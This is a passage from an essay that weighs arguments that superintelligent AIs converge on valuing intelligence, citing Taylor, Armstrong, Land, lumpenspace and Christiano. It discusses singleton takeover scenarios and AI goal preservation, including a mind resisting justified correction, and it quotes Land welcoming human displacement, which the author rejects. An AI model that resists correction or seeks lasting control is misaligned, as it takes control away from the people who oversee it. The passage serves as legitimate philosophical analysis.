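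Miller and colleagues also describe how goals might converge. Suppose many AIs have the same technology, compete so fiercely that a slight disadvantage is fatal, and can't agree to compete less. Each might give up nearly all of its original goal in favour of whatever goal makes others treat it well. If a single goal worked best, the survivors would share it. Miller and colleagues stress that this may not happen. For example, an aggressive agent does well among passive ones but badly against another aggressive agent, so the population could settle into a mixture of the two. Even if the agents did converge, their shared goal would be about survival and influence over others. Miller and colleagues expect convergence only among AIs that have all reached some maximum level of intelligence or of understanding of game theory, and an agent at that maximum would gain little by valuing intelligence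 more.

### When goals and beliefs are mixed

Jessica Taylor, a researcher who used to work at MIRI, doubts that goals and beliefs can be separated. She rejects the idea that intelligence and values are basically independent. She also rejects what she calls the diagonality thesis, that final goals tend to converge to a single point as intelligence increases. Her own view, the obliqueness thesis, is that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without making every agent's values the same.

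She rejects diagonality mainly because the standard theory of ideal rationality doesn't determine an agent's utility function or the probabilities it should give to claims it can never test. The theory requires only that the agent update its probabilities on evidence and maximise expected utility. Two ideal agents could therefore agree about everything they can test and still want different things.

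Taylor argues that no real agent is ideal, so this may not show that intelligence and values are independent. Calculating the best action takes far too much computing power in a complex world, so real minds use approximations, and their preferences are often inconsistent. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea. A trader could charge her a penny for each swap until she ran out of pennies. If she notices, she has a reason to change what she wants, so thinking can change her values. She could make her preferences consistent by reversing any one of the three, but her favourite drink would depend on which she reversed, and consistency alone gives her no reason to choose one over another. Bostrom adds that someone who doesn't expect to meet such a trader may have little reason to remove the inconsistency at all.

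Taylor formally models a limited reasoner as a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. It runs a market in which programs bet on the statements, and a theorem prover settles the bets. Some statements can't be proved or disproved, and their probabilities can end up anywhere. But it is hard to know in advance which statements are undecidable, and the algorithm keeps adjusting their probabilities to fit its other beliefs. If values are like these statements, reflection will change them even though no fact determines what they should finally be.

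Values can also change because an agent's concepts change. Miller and colleagues mention an AI that wants as many souls as possible to go to heaven and then learns that heaven doesn't exist. In a less drastic case, people who think whales are fish might build a program to maximise the weight of fish in the sea. Once it learns some biology, it could protect everything shaped like a fish, including whales, or only animals with gills, which would exclude them. The original goal doesn't settle which, because the people who wrote it hadn't distinguished the two groups.

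Some changes in concepts don't cause this problem. An agent that values water can go on valuing it after learning that it consists of molecules, because the new description only adds detail. Taylor's argument relies on cases where the old and new descriptions don't match as well, as with Newton's physics and relativity. She thinks that carrying a goal over then requires some distortion, and that researchers have found no satisfactory way to do it. A reader replied that a general method might still exist, and that the failure to find one so far is very weak evidence that the problem is unsolvable. This seems right, but until someone finds a method, the goal-preservation argument has a gap, because an agent can want to keep its goal without knowing what keeping it would mean.

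Taylor also thinks that intelligent agents notice more symmetries among the things they value and adjust their values to fit. As evidence, she says that people who have thought more about certain questions are more likely to accept some counterintuitive answers, such as that most people are far too cautious about bets. This evidence is fairly weak, since people who enjoy abstract arguments may be more likely to do both. Her rough guess is that values and intelligence are only 3 degrees away from full convergence, but she says it is unclear what question this number answers.

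Beliefs and values can also be hard to tell apart in an agent's behaviour. Suppose one walker thinks there is a 20% chance of rain and would pay $10 to avoid getting wet, and another thinks the chance is 40% and would pay $5. Both would pay up to $2 to borrow an umbrella. Taylor argues that if different combinations of belief and value can lead to the same choices, and thinking changes beliefs, then values are unlikely to be independent of thinking. She considers this weaker than her argument from limited reasoning. More evidence can sometimes separate beliefs from values. If a forecast made rain certain, the first walker would pay up to $10 for the umbrella and the second up to $5.

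Cannell goes further and treats both instrumental and final values as cached predictions, which are estimates a mind stores so it doesn't have to recompute them. If he is right, a mind could revise any of its values as it learns more. But a prediction has to be about something, such as reward in the temporal-difference rule, and correcting the prediction doesn't change what counts as reward.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that intelligence and values are inseparable. In its example, a shopper compares products by price, safety, sustainability and many other criteria. Even 24 criteria with only two grades each would give about 16.8 million possible combinations, and realistic decisions involve many more. No computer could evaluate every possibility, so a mind needs values to determine what is relevant before it starts calculating. Without them, it would face the frame problem,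 an endless search through mostly irrelevant possibilities. The paper argues that language models avoid this because they absorb human values along with human knowledge, so the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to them. It also argues that they take their goals from users and have no values of their own by which to choose new ones.

The frame problem is a good reason to think that an intelligent mind needs some values, but it doesn't show which ones. A paperclip maker needs to know what is relevant to paperclips. It could also use rough estimates, as chess programs do when they can't examine every possible game. If anything, the paper's argument counts against convergence on intelligence, because a mind that gave up all its other values would lose much of its basis for deciding what to think about.

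### Goals that restore themselves

A mind may be able to keep its goals even without an explicit goal to consult. In his 2026 essay *Goals That Grow Back*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel distinguishes three ways of having a goal. A goal is *stored* if a sentence somewhere in the system expresses it. It is *stable* if the system's deliberate changes to itself don't lead away from it. It is *possessed* if the system would regenerate it after someone deleted the sentence.

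Goertzel says that most current AI systems would fail this last test. If someone deletes a goal from a language model's prompt, nothing brings it back. But an honest person's honesty is also present in her habits, her relationships and her memories of the harm lies have done her. If she lost her explicit commitment to honesty, these would probably restore something similar.

He proposes to measure a system's drift, which is how far it has moved from secure possession of its goal. Drift stays limited as long as repair between changes removes more of it than the next change adds. Suppose each change adds up to 2 units of drift, and repair then halves the total. The drift can never exceed 4 units, however many changes occur, whereas without repair it could reach 2,000 after a thousand changes. If repair had twice as long and so removed three quarters of the drift, each change could add 3 units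 and the total would still never exceed 4.

This idea offers some support for the view that general means are durable. A habit of learning has probably left traces in more of a person's memories than a habit of collecting stamps, so it should be easier to restore. But the system would restore learning in the role it had in those memories, so if learning was a means to other things, it would be restored as a means.

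A reader of the essay pointed out that the measurement detects movement away from a goal but doesn't distinguish damage from justified correction. A mind that deeply possesses a goal could therefore resist a change it ought to make. This would apply equally to a mind devoted to curiosity and one devoted to money. The theory also lacks evidence so far, since Goertzel says the experiments are still to come.

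Goertzel accepts that goals should sometimes change, and gives himself as an example. At 18 he thought he would never have children, because they would distract him from his research. He now has five children and a grandchild, and still does research. One person's life is weak evidence, but here an intellectual with years to reflect gained a value he had once rejected for the sake of his work.

### Change is not convergence

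Taylor's arguments, if they succeed, show that reflection changes a mind's values. The convergence argument also needs the values of different minds to move towards the same point. Suppose two minds give curiosity 20% and 60% of the weight in their decisions. If each year of reflection halves each mind's distance from 100%, after five years the weights will be about 97.5% and 98.75%, which are almost equal. But if reflection moves the first towards 30% and the second towards 80%, both minds become more curious while the gap between them grows. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter would have to start with minds that had different values, let them reflect, and see whether the differences shrank. Even if they did, the minds might be converging on consistency or survival instead of intelligence.

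Stuart Armstrong makes a similar distinction in *General Purpose Intelligence* between two ways orthogonality could fail. *Incompleteness* would mean that no superintelligence designed by humans could have certain large categories of goals, while *convergence* would mean that every such superintelligence would have one of a small set of goals. Evidence for incompleteness isn't enough to establish convergence. Even if no superintelligence could want to maximise the number of souls in heaven, for example, superintelligences could still want many other things.

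Armstrong defends a restricted form of the orthogonality thesis, on which highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal. He excludes goals that are too complex for an agent to use and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as a wish to be less efficient. His thesis therefore doesn't directly cover an agent that values its intelligence for its own sake, but it implies that other highly intelligent agents could have different goals.

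Armstrong argues against convergence because it would mean that, for most goals, anyone who tried to build a superintelligence that shared their goal would fail, even if they knew about the convergence and did everything they could to avoid it. An agent that improved itself would also fail to keep its goal. Armstrong quotes a commenter who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

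He also considers an oracle, a superintelligent AI that only answers questions. Anyone who built one could connect it to a human-level AI with any goal. The human-level AI would ask the oracle what each action would lead to and choose the one that best served its goal, so the combined system would be superintelligent and keep the original goal. Convergence would therefore imply that nobody could ever build an oracle.

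This is a strong reply to the diagonality thesis but a weaker one to obliqueness. Taylor's claim is about how values tend to change as minds become more intelligent, and she could accept that exceptions are possible. The oracle would also have to explain its answers in concepts the human-level AI understood, which might require the same translation that she finds unsatisfactory. Armstrong says his arguments make his thesis more likely for agents we could build but don't prove it.

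Some people argue that goals will converge because a superintelligence won't end up with the goals its designers intended. Armstrong asks why this should lead to convergence instead of divergence, since accidents and faulty designs could produce a much wider range of goals.

He even uses the change from means to ends to show how varied final goals could be. He thinks people's instrumental goals are far more varied than their final ones, and include filling in forms, walking dogs and putting sharks into tanks. He imagines an AI in which one part threatens another to make it pursue whatever goal the designers choose. If the threatened part were anything like a human being, he expects it would soon adopt that goal as its own, as some hostages come to sympathise with their captors. A means would then become an end, as *Human motivation* predicts, but the end could be almost anything.

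## Does competition favour agents that value intelligence for its own sake?

Even if minds acquire many different final values, competition could remove most of those values. On the selection reading, this can happen without any mind changing what it wants. Minds that value intelligence for its own sake gain more resources or have more descendants than other minds, until hardly any of the others remain.

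### Land's argument

The best-known defender of this view is the English philosopher Nick Land. In 1994 he wrote, "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future". As d'Ancona explains in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, Land's ideas seemed like fringe raving until technology billionaires and far-right thinkers took them up.

Land starts from the means that Omohundro thought almost any advanced AI would pursue, such as self-preservation, efficiency, resources and creativity. He argues that these are the only real purposes there are, whereas most writers treat them as means to whatever the AI finally wants. Pollack quotes him in *Of Machines and Monkeys*: "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value." Hypertrophy is overgrowth. On this view, parents' love for their children began as a way of spreading genes and grew into an end in itself.

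Land thinks the drive to improve one's own intelligence includes all other drives. He therefore expects that a mind using its intelligence only to become more intelligent will outcompete any mind using it for something else.

Pollack finds the claim about nature plausible, since evolution could explain why people care about justice, loyalty and love. But the claim is about where final values come from, and evolution has left people with many of them. It is also doubtful that these values began as means. Genes don't want anything, so no mind ever loved its children for the sake of its genes and later came to love them for themselves. The argument therefore depends mainly on competition.

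### A version for AI researchers

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), an essay by the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace, restates Land's case but drops several claims that critics usually attack. Lumpenspace accepts that intelligence doesn't make a mind moral, that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible, and that no argument could persuade every mind. Lumpenspace also accepts that an AI could understand human morality perfectly and not care about it, and offers no assurance that the agents that win the competition would be kind to people.

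Among agents that improve themselves and compete in complicated environments, lumpenspace expects those whose goals involve intelligence, open options and a better understanding of the world to have a systematic advantage. This claim about which minds last is compatible with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which is only about which minds are possible. Taylor, who thinks intelligence changes values without making them all the same, also suggests that some possible combinations of goal and intelligence may be much more likely than others. One critic in the discussion of lumpenspace's essay said it was trivially true that competition favours some goals over others, which is fair but doesn't settle which goals it favours.

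Lumpenspace's reason for choosing intelligence is that it works everywhere. A claw or a shell helps an animal in one way of life, while intelligence helps it adapt to any. A simple goal, by contrast, is supposed to be a burden. To keep maximising paperclips, an agent must do all of the following:

- learn enough physics, biology, economics and strategy to defeat its rivals;
- keep the idea of a paperclip coherent while its understanding of the world changes radically;
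- go on treating paperclips as its final goal after learning that it acquired the goal by accident;
- resist changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptive;
- defend its territory against agents that pursue general capability directly.

The second item is the hidden disadvantage, according to lumpenspace. "Paperclip" is a human-scale concept, so an agent that thinks in terms of fundamental physics has to keep translating it. People do this well enough to buy paperclips, but lumpenspace argues that in ruthless competition, an agent that has to translate may lose to one that doesn't.

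This disadvantage could exist, but there are two reasons to doubt that it is decisive. First, an agent that hasn't started making paperclips can mostly ignore the concept of a paperclip and study physics as any other agent would. Second, the concept of intelligence needs translating too, and it seems harder to define than a paperclip. The designs for knowledge-seekers showed that an agent behaves very differently depending on whether it values surprise, accurate prediction or progress. An agent devoted to "more intelligence" would have to decide which of these it meant, and decide again whenever its theory of minds changed.

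Lumpenspace anticipates the reply that a paperclip maximiser could do science and collect computing power "for now". Lumpenspace grants that an agent can use intelligence without valuing it for its own sake, but says that selection also depends on whether an agent's motives hold up under reflection and unexpected events. The argument therefore involves two mechanisms: serving a goal slows an agent's growth, and some goals are more likely than others to change.

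### How a small cost adds up

Suppose two types of agent start with equal resources. The first reinvests its whole yield and grows at 5% a year. The second spends a fiftieth of its yield on paperclips, so it grows at 4.9%. With continuous compounding, the second type's size relative to the first halves about every 693 years (ln 2 / 0.001). After 10,000 years, the first is about 22,000 times as large.

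Over an indefinite horizon, any constant disadvantage is decisive, however small. This is the best argument for the selection reading, but it depends on the disadvantage staying constant. The table shows the size of the type that makes paperclips as a percentage of its rival's, for four ways the disadvantage might change. In all but the last, it starts at 0.1% a year.

| Cost of serving the goal | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years | After 100,000 years |
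|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.1% a year | 37% | 0.005% | almost 0% |
| Falls in proportion to 1/(1 + t/100) after t years | 79% | 63% | 50% |
| Falls by 1% of itself each year | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Zero | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the third row, the yearly losses add up to no more than 10% (0.1%/1%). In the second row, the yearly loss also approaches zero, but the total grows without limit, so the agent keeps falling further behind. It takes about 100,000 years to fall to half its rival's size and about 100 million to fall to a quarter. How far the agent eventually falls behind therefore depends on whether its total loss has a limit, and showing that some yearly loss will always remain doesn't settle that.

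There is probably a limit to how much translating a goal sets an agent back. Working out what counts as a paperclip under a new theory of physics is research, and a large agent doesn't have to do more of it than a small one. Suppose this research takes a fixed amount of resources each year, equal to 0.1% of what the agent has at the start. If the agent grows at about 5% a year, the share of its resources used for translation falls by about 5% a year, and the total loss is only about 2%. For translation to be decisive, the work would have to grow as fast as the agent does.

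An agent can also survive while its share falls. The agent that gives up a constant 0.1% still grows at 4.9% a year, so it makes more paperclips every year even as it becomes a tiny part of the total. It is in danger only when the two types need the same limited resources, or when the larger one attacks.

Growth also won't stay exponential if the speed of light limits expansion. Suppose two agents spread through space in opposite directions and one is 0.1% slower. The slower agent will always control 0.999³, or about 99.7%, of the volume the faster one controls. The handicap becomes serious again if the faster agent can go round the slower one and take the space in front of it.

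### Copying the winning strategy

An agent can avoid the competitive disadvantage of pursuing its goal by postponing that goal and doing whatever its most successful rival does in the meantime. The AI researcher Paul Christiano discussed a version of this idea in 2019 as "the strategy-stealing assumption". He suggested that for any strategy an AI with alien goals could use to gain lasting influence, people with similar resources could use an analogous one. If people controlled 99% of the world's resources at the start, they might hope to keep about 99% of the influence. The name comes from game theory, where mathematicians sometimes prove that one player can do at least as well as the other by borrowing the other's strategy.

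A paperclip maximiser could copy the strategy of an agent that values intelligence for its own sake. If the two then behave identically, selection favours neither. A population that begins with 90% paperclip maximisers and 10% agents that value intelligence will, on average, keep those proportions. If total resources are fixed and pass between agents at random, one type will eventually hold everything. Each type's chance of doing so equals its starting share, so the paperclip maximisers would win 90% of the time. Only one value would still survive over an indefinite horizon, but which one would be a matter of chance.

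Christiano treated the assumption as a starting point and listed many ways it could fail. Some goals may be harder than others to build into an AI, so those who hold them would have less capable AI helpers. People also want to stay alive and comfortable during the competition, which limits the strategies they can copy. An agent that has always wanted only the final result has neither problem. These exceptions favour goals that are easy to specify and can be pursued later, but such goals don't have to be about intelligence.

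As in the earlier investment example, an agent that wants paperclips must also decide when to stop growing and start making them. If it starts while its rivals are still growing, it falls behind them, but if it never starts, it makes no paperclips. In a population of agents with many different goals, those that wait longest grow relative to the rest.

The economist Robin Hanson has argued that competition selects for this sort of patience. In sexual reproduction, a child has a 50% chance of inheriting a particular gene from a parent. Other things being equal, a gene therefore benefits as much from one unit of help to the parent now as from two units to the child a generation later. If a generation lasts 30 years, this amounts to discounting the future at about 2.3% a year. Companies, investment funds and AIs that copy themselves whole don't lose half of themselves in each generation, so the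 most successful of them should discount much less.

If this is right, competition favours a long time horizon, which agrees with part of the argument for convergence. But a patient agent can want anything. In the investment example, whether an agent reinvested depended on its discount rate, not on what it wanted. An impatient agent that values knowledge will therefore lose to a patient one that values paperclips.

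### Loving intelligence has a cost too

Any final value can draw resources away from growth, though we have so far ignored this for the agent that values intelligence. If that agent spends a fiftieth of its yield on a branch of cosmology that will never be useful, its growth falls by the same 0.1 percentage points as if it had made paperclips, and it loses to rivals at the same rate.

In the earlier example of complementary means, suppose one agent treats cognition as a means and puts the best share, 30%, into it, while another values cognition for its own sake and puts in 90%. The first grows by 5% a year and the second by 1.8%, so the second agent's size relative to the first halves about every 22 years. An agent that puts in 35% also falls behind, but its relative size takes about 2,500 years to halve.

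These numbers depend on the formula chosen for the example. If more intelligence always raised growth by more than anything else could, the agent that values intelligence for its own sake would make the same investments as the agent that values only growth. The first agent can therefore at best match the second, and it falls behind whenever something other than intelligence is the best investment.

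A defender's best answer is that the tie depends on agents knowing which investment is best. When nobody can foresee which research will prove useful, an agent that studies everything may make discoveries that a more calculating rival misses. The bonus for learning helped a short-sighted agent with two levers in this way. Just as selection could favour some fear of heights among animals that underestimate the danger of falling, it could then favour some love of knowledge among minds that tend to underestimate its usefulness, but only enough to correct the error.

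Several critics have pointed out that intelligence uses up resources. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* raises the possibility that finding and running an improvement to intelligence takes more resources than it brings in. A rational agent might then do better to acquire more efficient sensors, or to get on with its goal. One participant in the discussion of lumpenspace's essay argued from physics that all thinking takes energy an agent could use for something else, so competition removes unnecessary intelligence. In this critic's view, intelligence has increased so far because it kept opening up new sources of energy. If the sources ever run out, the most competitive thing might be a kind of locust, a self-copying space probe with just enough intelligence to spread and consume.

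Others replied that intelligence also helps agents obtain energy, and that the species that thinks most has gained control of most of the energy available on Earth. They added that a small fleet of probes with a good strategy would beat a larger one with a poor strategy. Lumpenspace said that intelligence is the capacity to think hard when necessary, which is different from thinking hard all the time. These are good answers to the claim that stupid agents will win, but an agent that thinks only as much as it needs to is treating thought as a means.

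### When goals don't stay put

The other mechanism is that some goals may be more likely to change. Lumpenspace argues that a drive attached to a powerful intelligence doesn't keep its original narrow object, and gives examples from humans. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for exploring the next valley, and their descendants now map the radiation left over from the early universe. The desire for status led to mathematics, rockets and "people ruining their lives over chess".

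This is reasonable evidence that human goals broaden, but rockets, pure mathematics and chess are different goals. Other examples, such as monasteries and birth control, also show that a value can spread without helping its holders to reproduce. A celibate order of scholars, for instance, survives by recruiting people born outside it. Whether competition favours a value therefore depends on how the value spreads.

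Changes in agents' goals can also work against the value that competition favours. Suppose agents that value intelligence for its own sake grow their resources 0.1 percentage points a year faster than other agents, but copying errors, persuasion or reflection shift 0.02% of those resources to agents with other goals each year. If nothing shifts the other way, the two effects balance when agents with other goals hold 0.02/0.1, or 20%, of all resources. If the annual shift is 0.05%, they hold half, and if it is 0.1% or more, the agents that value intelligence for its own sake eventually disappear despite their faster growth.

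Value drift helps the argument only if more agents drift towards loving intelligence than away from it. Lumpenspace expects this because a reflective agent would notice that its goal was an accident of its training. A critic replied that the agent would notice this and not care. People know that their love for their children is a product of evolution, and most still love them.

Lumpenspace would be less confident in the essay's argument if increasingly capable models kept their literal training goals through big changes in their concepts, or if, in complex environments, agents with narrow goals regularly beat agents that optimise for intelligence. But a narrow agent could lose because it ignored useful means, so a fair test would compare the intelligence-optimising agent with one that used intelligence just as freely but valued it only for its results.

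### A winner that ends the competition

Selection requires competitors, and there may not be any for long. Bostrom and others have considered a singleton, a single agent or government that controls everything at the highest level. If an agent with a simple goal became a singleton, it might never have to compete again. Lumpenspace calls this the strongest objection.

An agent that grows 0.1% a year more slowly than its rival loses about 1% of its relative size in ten years. If one AI takes lasting control within a decade, so small a handicap will hardly affect which AI it is, and a head start or a lucky discovery will matter much more. An agent with this handicap that begins with twice its rival's resources keeps its lead for about 693 years.

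Lumpenspace answers that an agent that has become a singleton must still watch for new threats, repair itself, manage a solar system and control its own descendants. In the discussion, lumpenspace compared such an agent with Rome, the Mongol khanate and the British Empire, each of which dominated its world and then decayed as competition resumed among its parts.

The answer gives a singleton a reason to remain intelligent, but a singleton that wants paperclips can do so in order to make them. The comparison with historical empires is also weaker than it looks, because empires consisted of millions of people with their own ambitions who died every few decades, whereas a singleton could consist of copies that all want the same thing. It could also check the copies against one another. If a stored goal has a one-in-a-million chance of corruption each year, and the singleton keeps three independent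 copies and restores any that disagrees with the other two, the chance that two go wrong in the same year is about three in a trillion.

Copying errors are easier to correct than changes in how the singleton understands its goal. If it learns something that changes what "paperclip" means to it, all its copies may reinterpret the goal in the same way, and comparing them won't reveal the change. Parts of it sent to distant stars might also learn different things and become rivals. Lumpenspace is probably right that a singleton wouldn't be perfectly stable for ever. But instability alone doesn't push its goals towards valuing intelligence in particular. Competition between its parts might, but that argument faces the problems described earlier.

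### What biology suggests

Evolution, the longest competition we can observe, offers some support for the view that intelligence tends to win. Apes, elephants, dolphins, crows, parrots and octopuses all solve difficult problems, and several of these lineages evolved intelligence independently. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had a very simple nervous system.

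Most of life has done without intelligence. Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated in 2018 that plants make up about 80% of the mass of living things, measured by carbon, and bacteria most of the rest. People account for about 0.01%. But by the same estimates, people and their livestock make up about 96% of the mass of all mammals, so the most intelligent species has done very well among the animals that compete with it most directly.

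Brains also shrink when they aren't worth the energy they use. *Myotragus*, a goat-like animal that lived on Majorca without predators, had a brain about half the size expected for its weight. Domestic pigs and sheep have smaller brains than their wild relatives. Common shrews' brains shrink for the winter, when food is scarce, and partly regrow in spring.

Breeding experiments show the trade-off directly. In 2003 Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki reported that fruit flies bred to learn better had larvae that competed less well for scarce food. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies for larger or smaller brains, and brain size differed by about 9% within two generations. The large-brained females did better on a test that involved telling numbers apart, but the large-brained fish had smaller guts and produced about 19% fewer young in their first brood. In a later experiment with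 predators, large-brained females survived better, so whether a larger brain was an advantage depended on the environment.

This is to be expected, because natural selection favours whatever traits help an organism leave more descendants than its current rivals, whether or not those traits make it more intelligent. A slightly less intelligent guppy with a better gut may leave more descendants than a smarter one.

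A commenter on *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argued that ants are enormously successful because they fit their surroundings so well. The commenter suggested that small digital agents might do even better, since they could copy themselves very easily and take useful mechanisms from competitors far more reliably than animals can through DNA. Huge numbers of quick, varied agents might then overwhelm a few very clever ones. Lumpenspace replied that ants aren't competing with us to rule the universe, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt.

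We have never managed this with bacteria, which keep evolving resistance to antibiotics. But they haven't displaced us either, and perhaps the most likely result is the usual one in nature, where intelligent and simple organisms live alongside, and often inside, each other. The biological evidence is about having intelligence, and we can learn little from it about valuing intelligence. A crow that solves puzzles to get food, for example, is evidence that puzzle-solving is useful. Animals do have curiosity, as the rats in fresh bedding showed, but no lineage seems to have evolved to care about it more than food, safety and offspring.

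### Forecast and approval

Land also welcomes the future he predicts. Pollack describes him as preferring a world in which the greatest possible intelligence is the highest good, even if human beings and their concerns, which Land calls "monkey business", disappear. *Paperclips can't fight back* quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil's claim that turning "dumb" matter into intelligence is "the ultimate destiny" of the universe. "Destiny" suggests both that something will happen and that it should. But even if an epidemic were certain to kill everyone, it wouldn't follow that it should, so the two claims need separate support.

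One of Land's arguments for approval is a variation on Gandhi's pill, in which the pill makes Gandhi far more intelligent instead of making him want to kill. It may also change his values in ways he can't foresee. Land thinks Gandhi should take it, because he has no more reliable guide to the right thing than intelligence. If he refused, he would be relying on his less intelligent mind to judge that the more intelligent one would be wrong.

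A critic of the argument pointed out that Gandhi has other choices. He could look for a safer way to become more intelligent, or first try to work out what it would mean to preserve his values. Land's question also treats intelligence as a means of finding the right thing to do. A patient can trust a doctor's judgement about health more than their own without thinking medical judgement is the highest good.

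Lumpenspace says that a universe full of paperclips would be worthless, and that increasing intelligence is the only process we know of that creates new value. Lumpenspace adds that value might consist of richer understanding, agency and beauty, and that human brains may not be the only things that can produce them. But this makes intelligence one good among several, and beauty isn't a kind of intelligence just because making it takes intelligence. Lumpenspace ends the essay by doubting that a real superintelligence would spend the stars on paperclips "when they could buy higher capacity for spending stars". One could ask what that capacity is for, as Yudkowsky asked Roko about driving around with no destination.

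A commenter on Pollack's post argued more practically that because intelligence survives, even people who don't value it above everything else would do well to side with it. This is sensible advice about means, but someone who wants friendship to last gains nothing by helping agents that don't care about friendship inherit the universe, even if those agents are certain to win. Anyone who approved of whatever wins would also have to approve of the locusts if they won.

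Pollack says he is "with the monkeys". He argues that if there are purposes beyond nature, Land can't know we won't find them, and that if there aren't, Pollack is free to choose his own, such as helping human societies be healthy and happy. Many philosophers would say there are more possibilities than these two. But he is right that the absence of a higher purpose wouldn't oblige anyone to adopt Land's.

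People already defend what they value against selection. A cancer cell outcompetes its neighbours by dividing faster, but people don't think it should be allowed to spread. The body has ways of suppressing such cells, and doctors help when those fail. Similarly, zoos fence lions off from the other animals, which the lions would probably outcompete.

Something similar might work among agents with different goals. If they all agreed to give up 0.1% of growth a year for something they cared about, such as leaving inhabited planets alone, none of them would fall behind the others. Someone would have to enforce the agreement for as long as it lasted, and an agent that cheated in secret would grow slightly faster than the rest. But if it began with a thousandth of their resources, it would need about 6,900 years to catch up, so the others would have a long time to notice.
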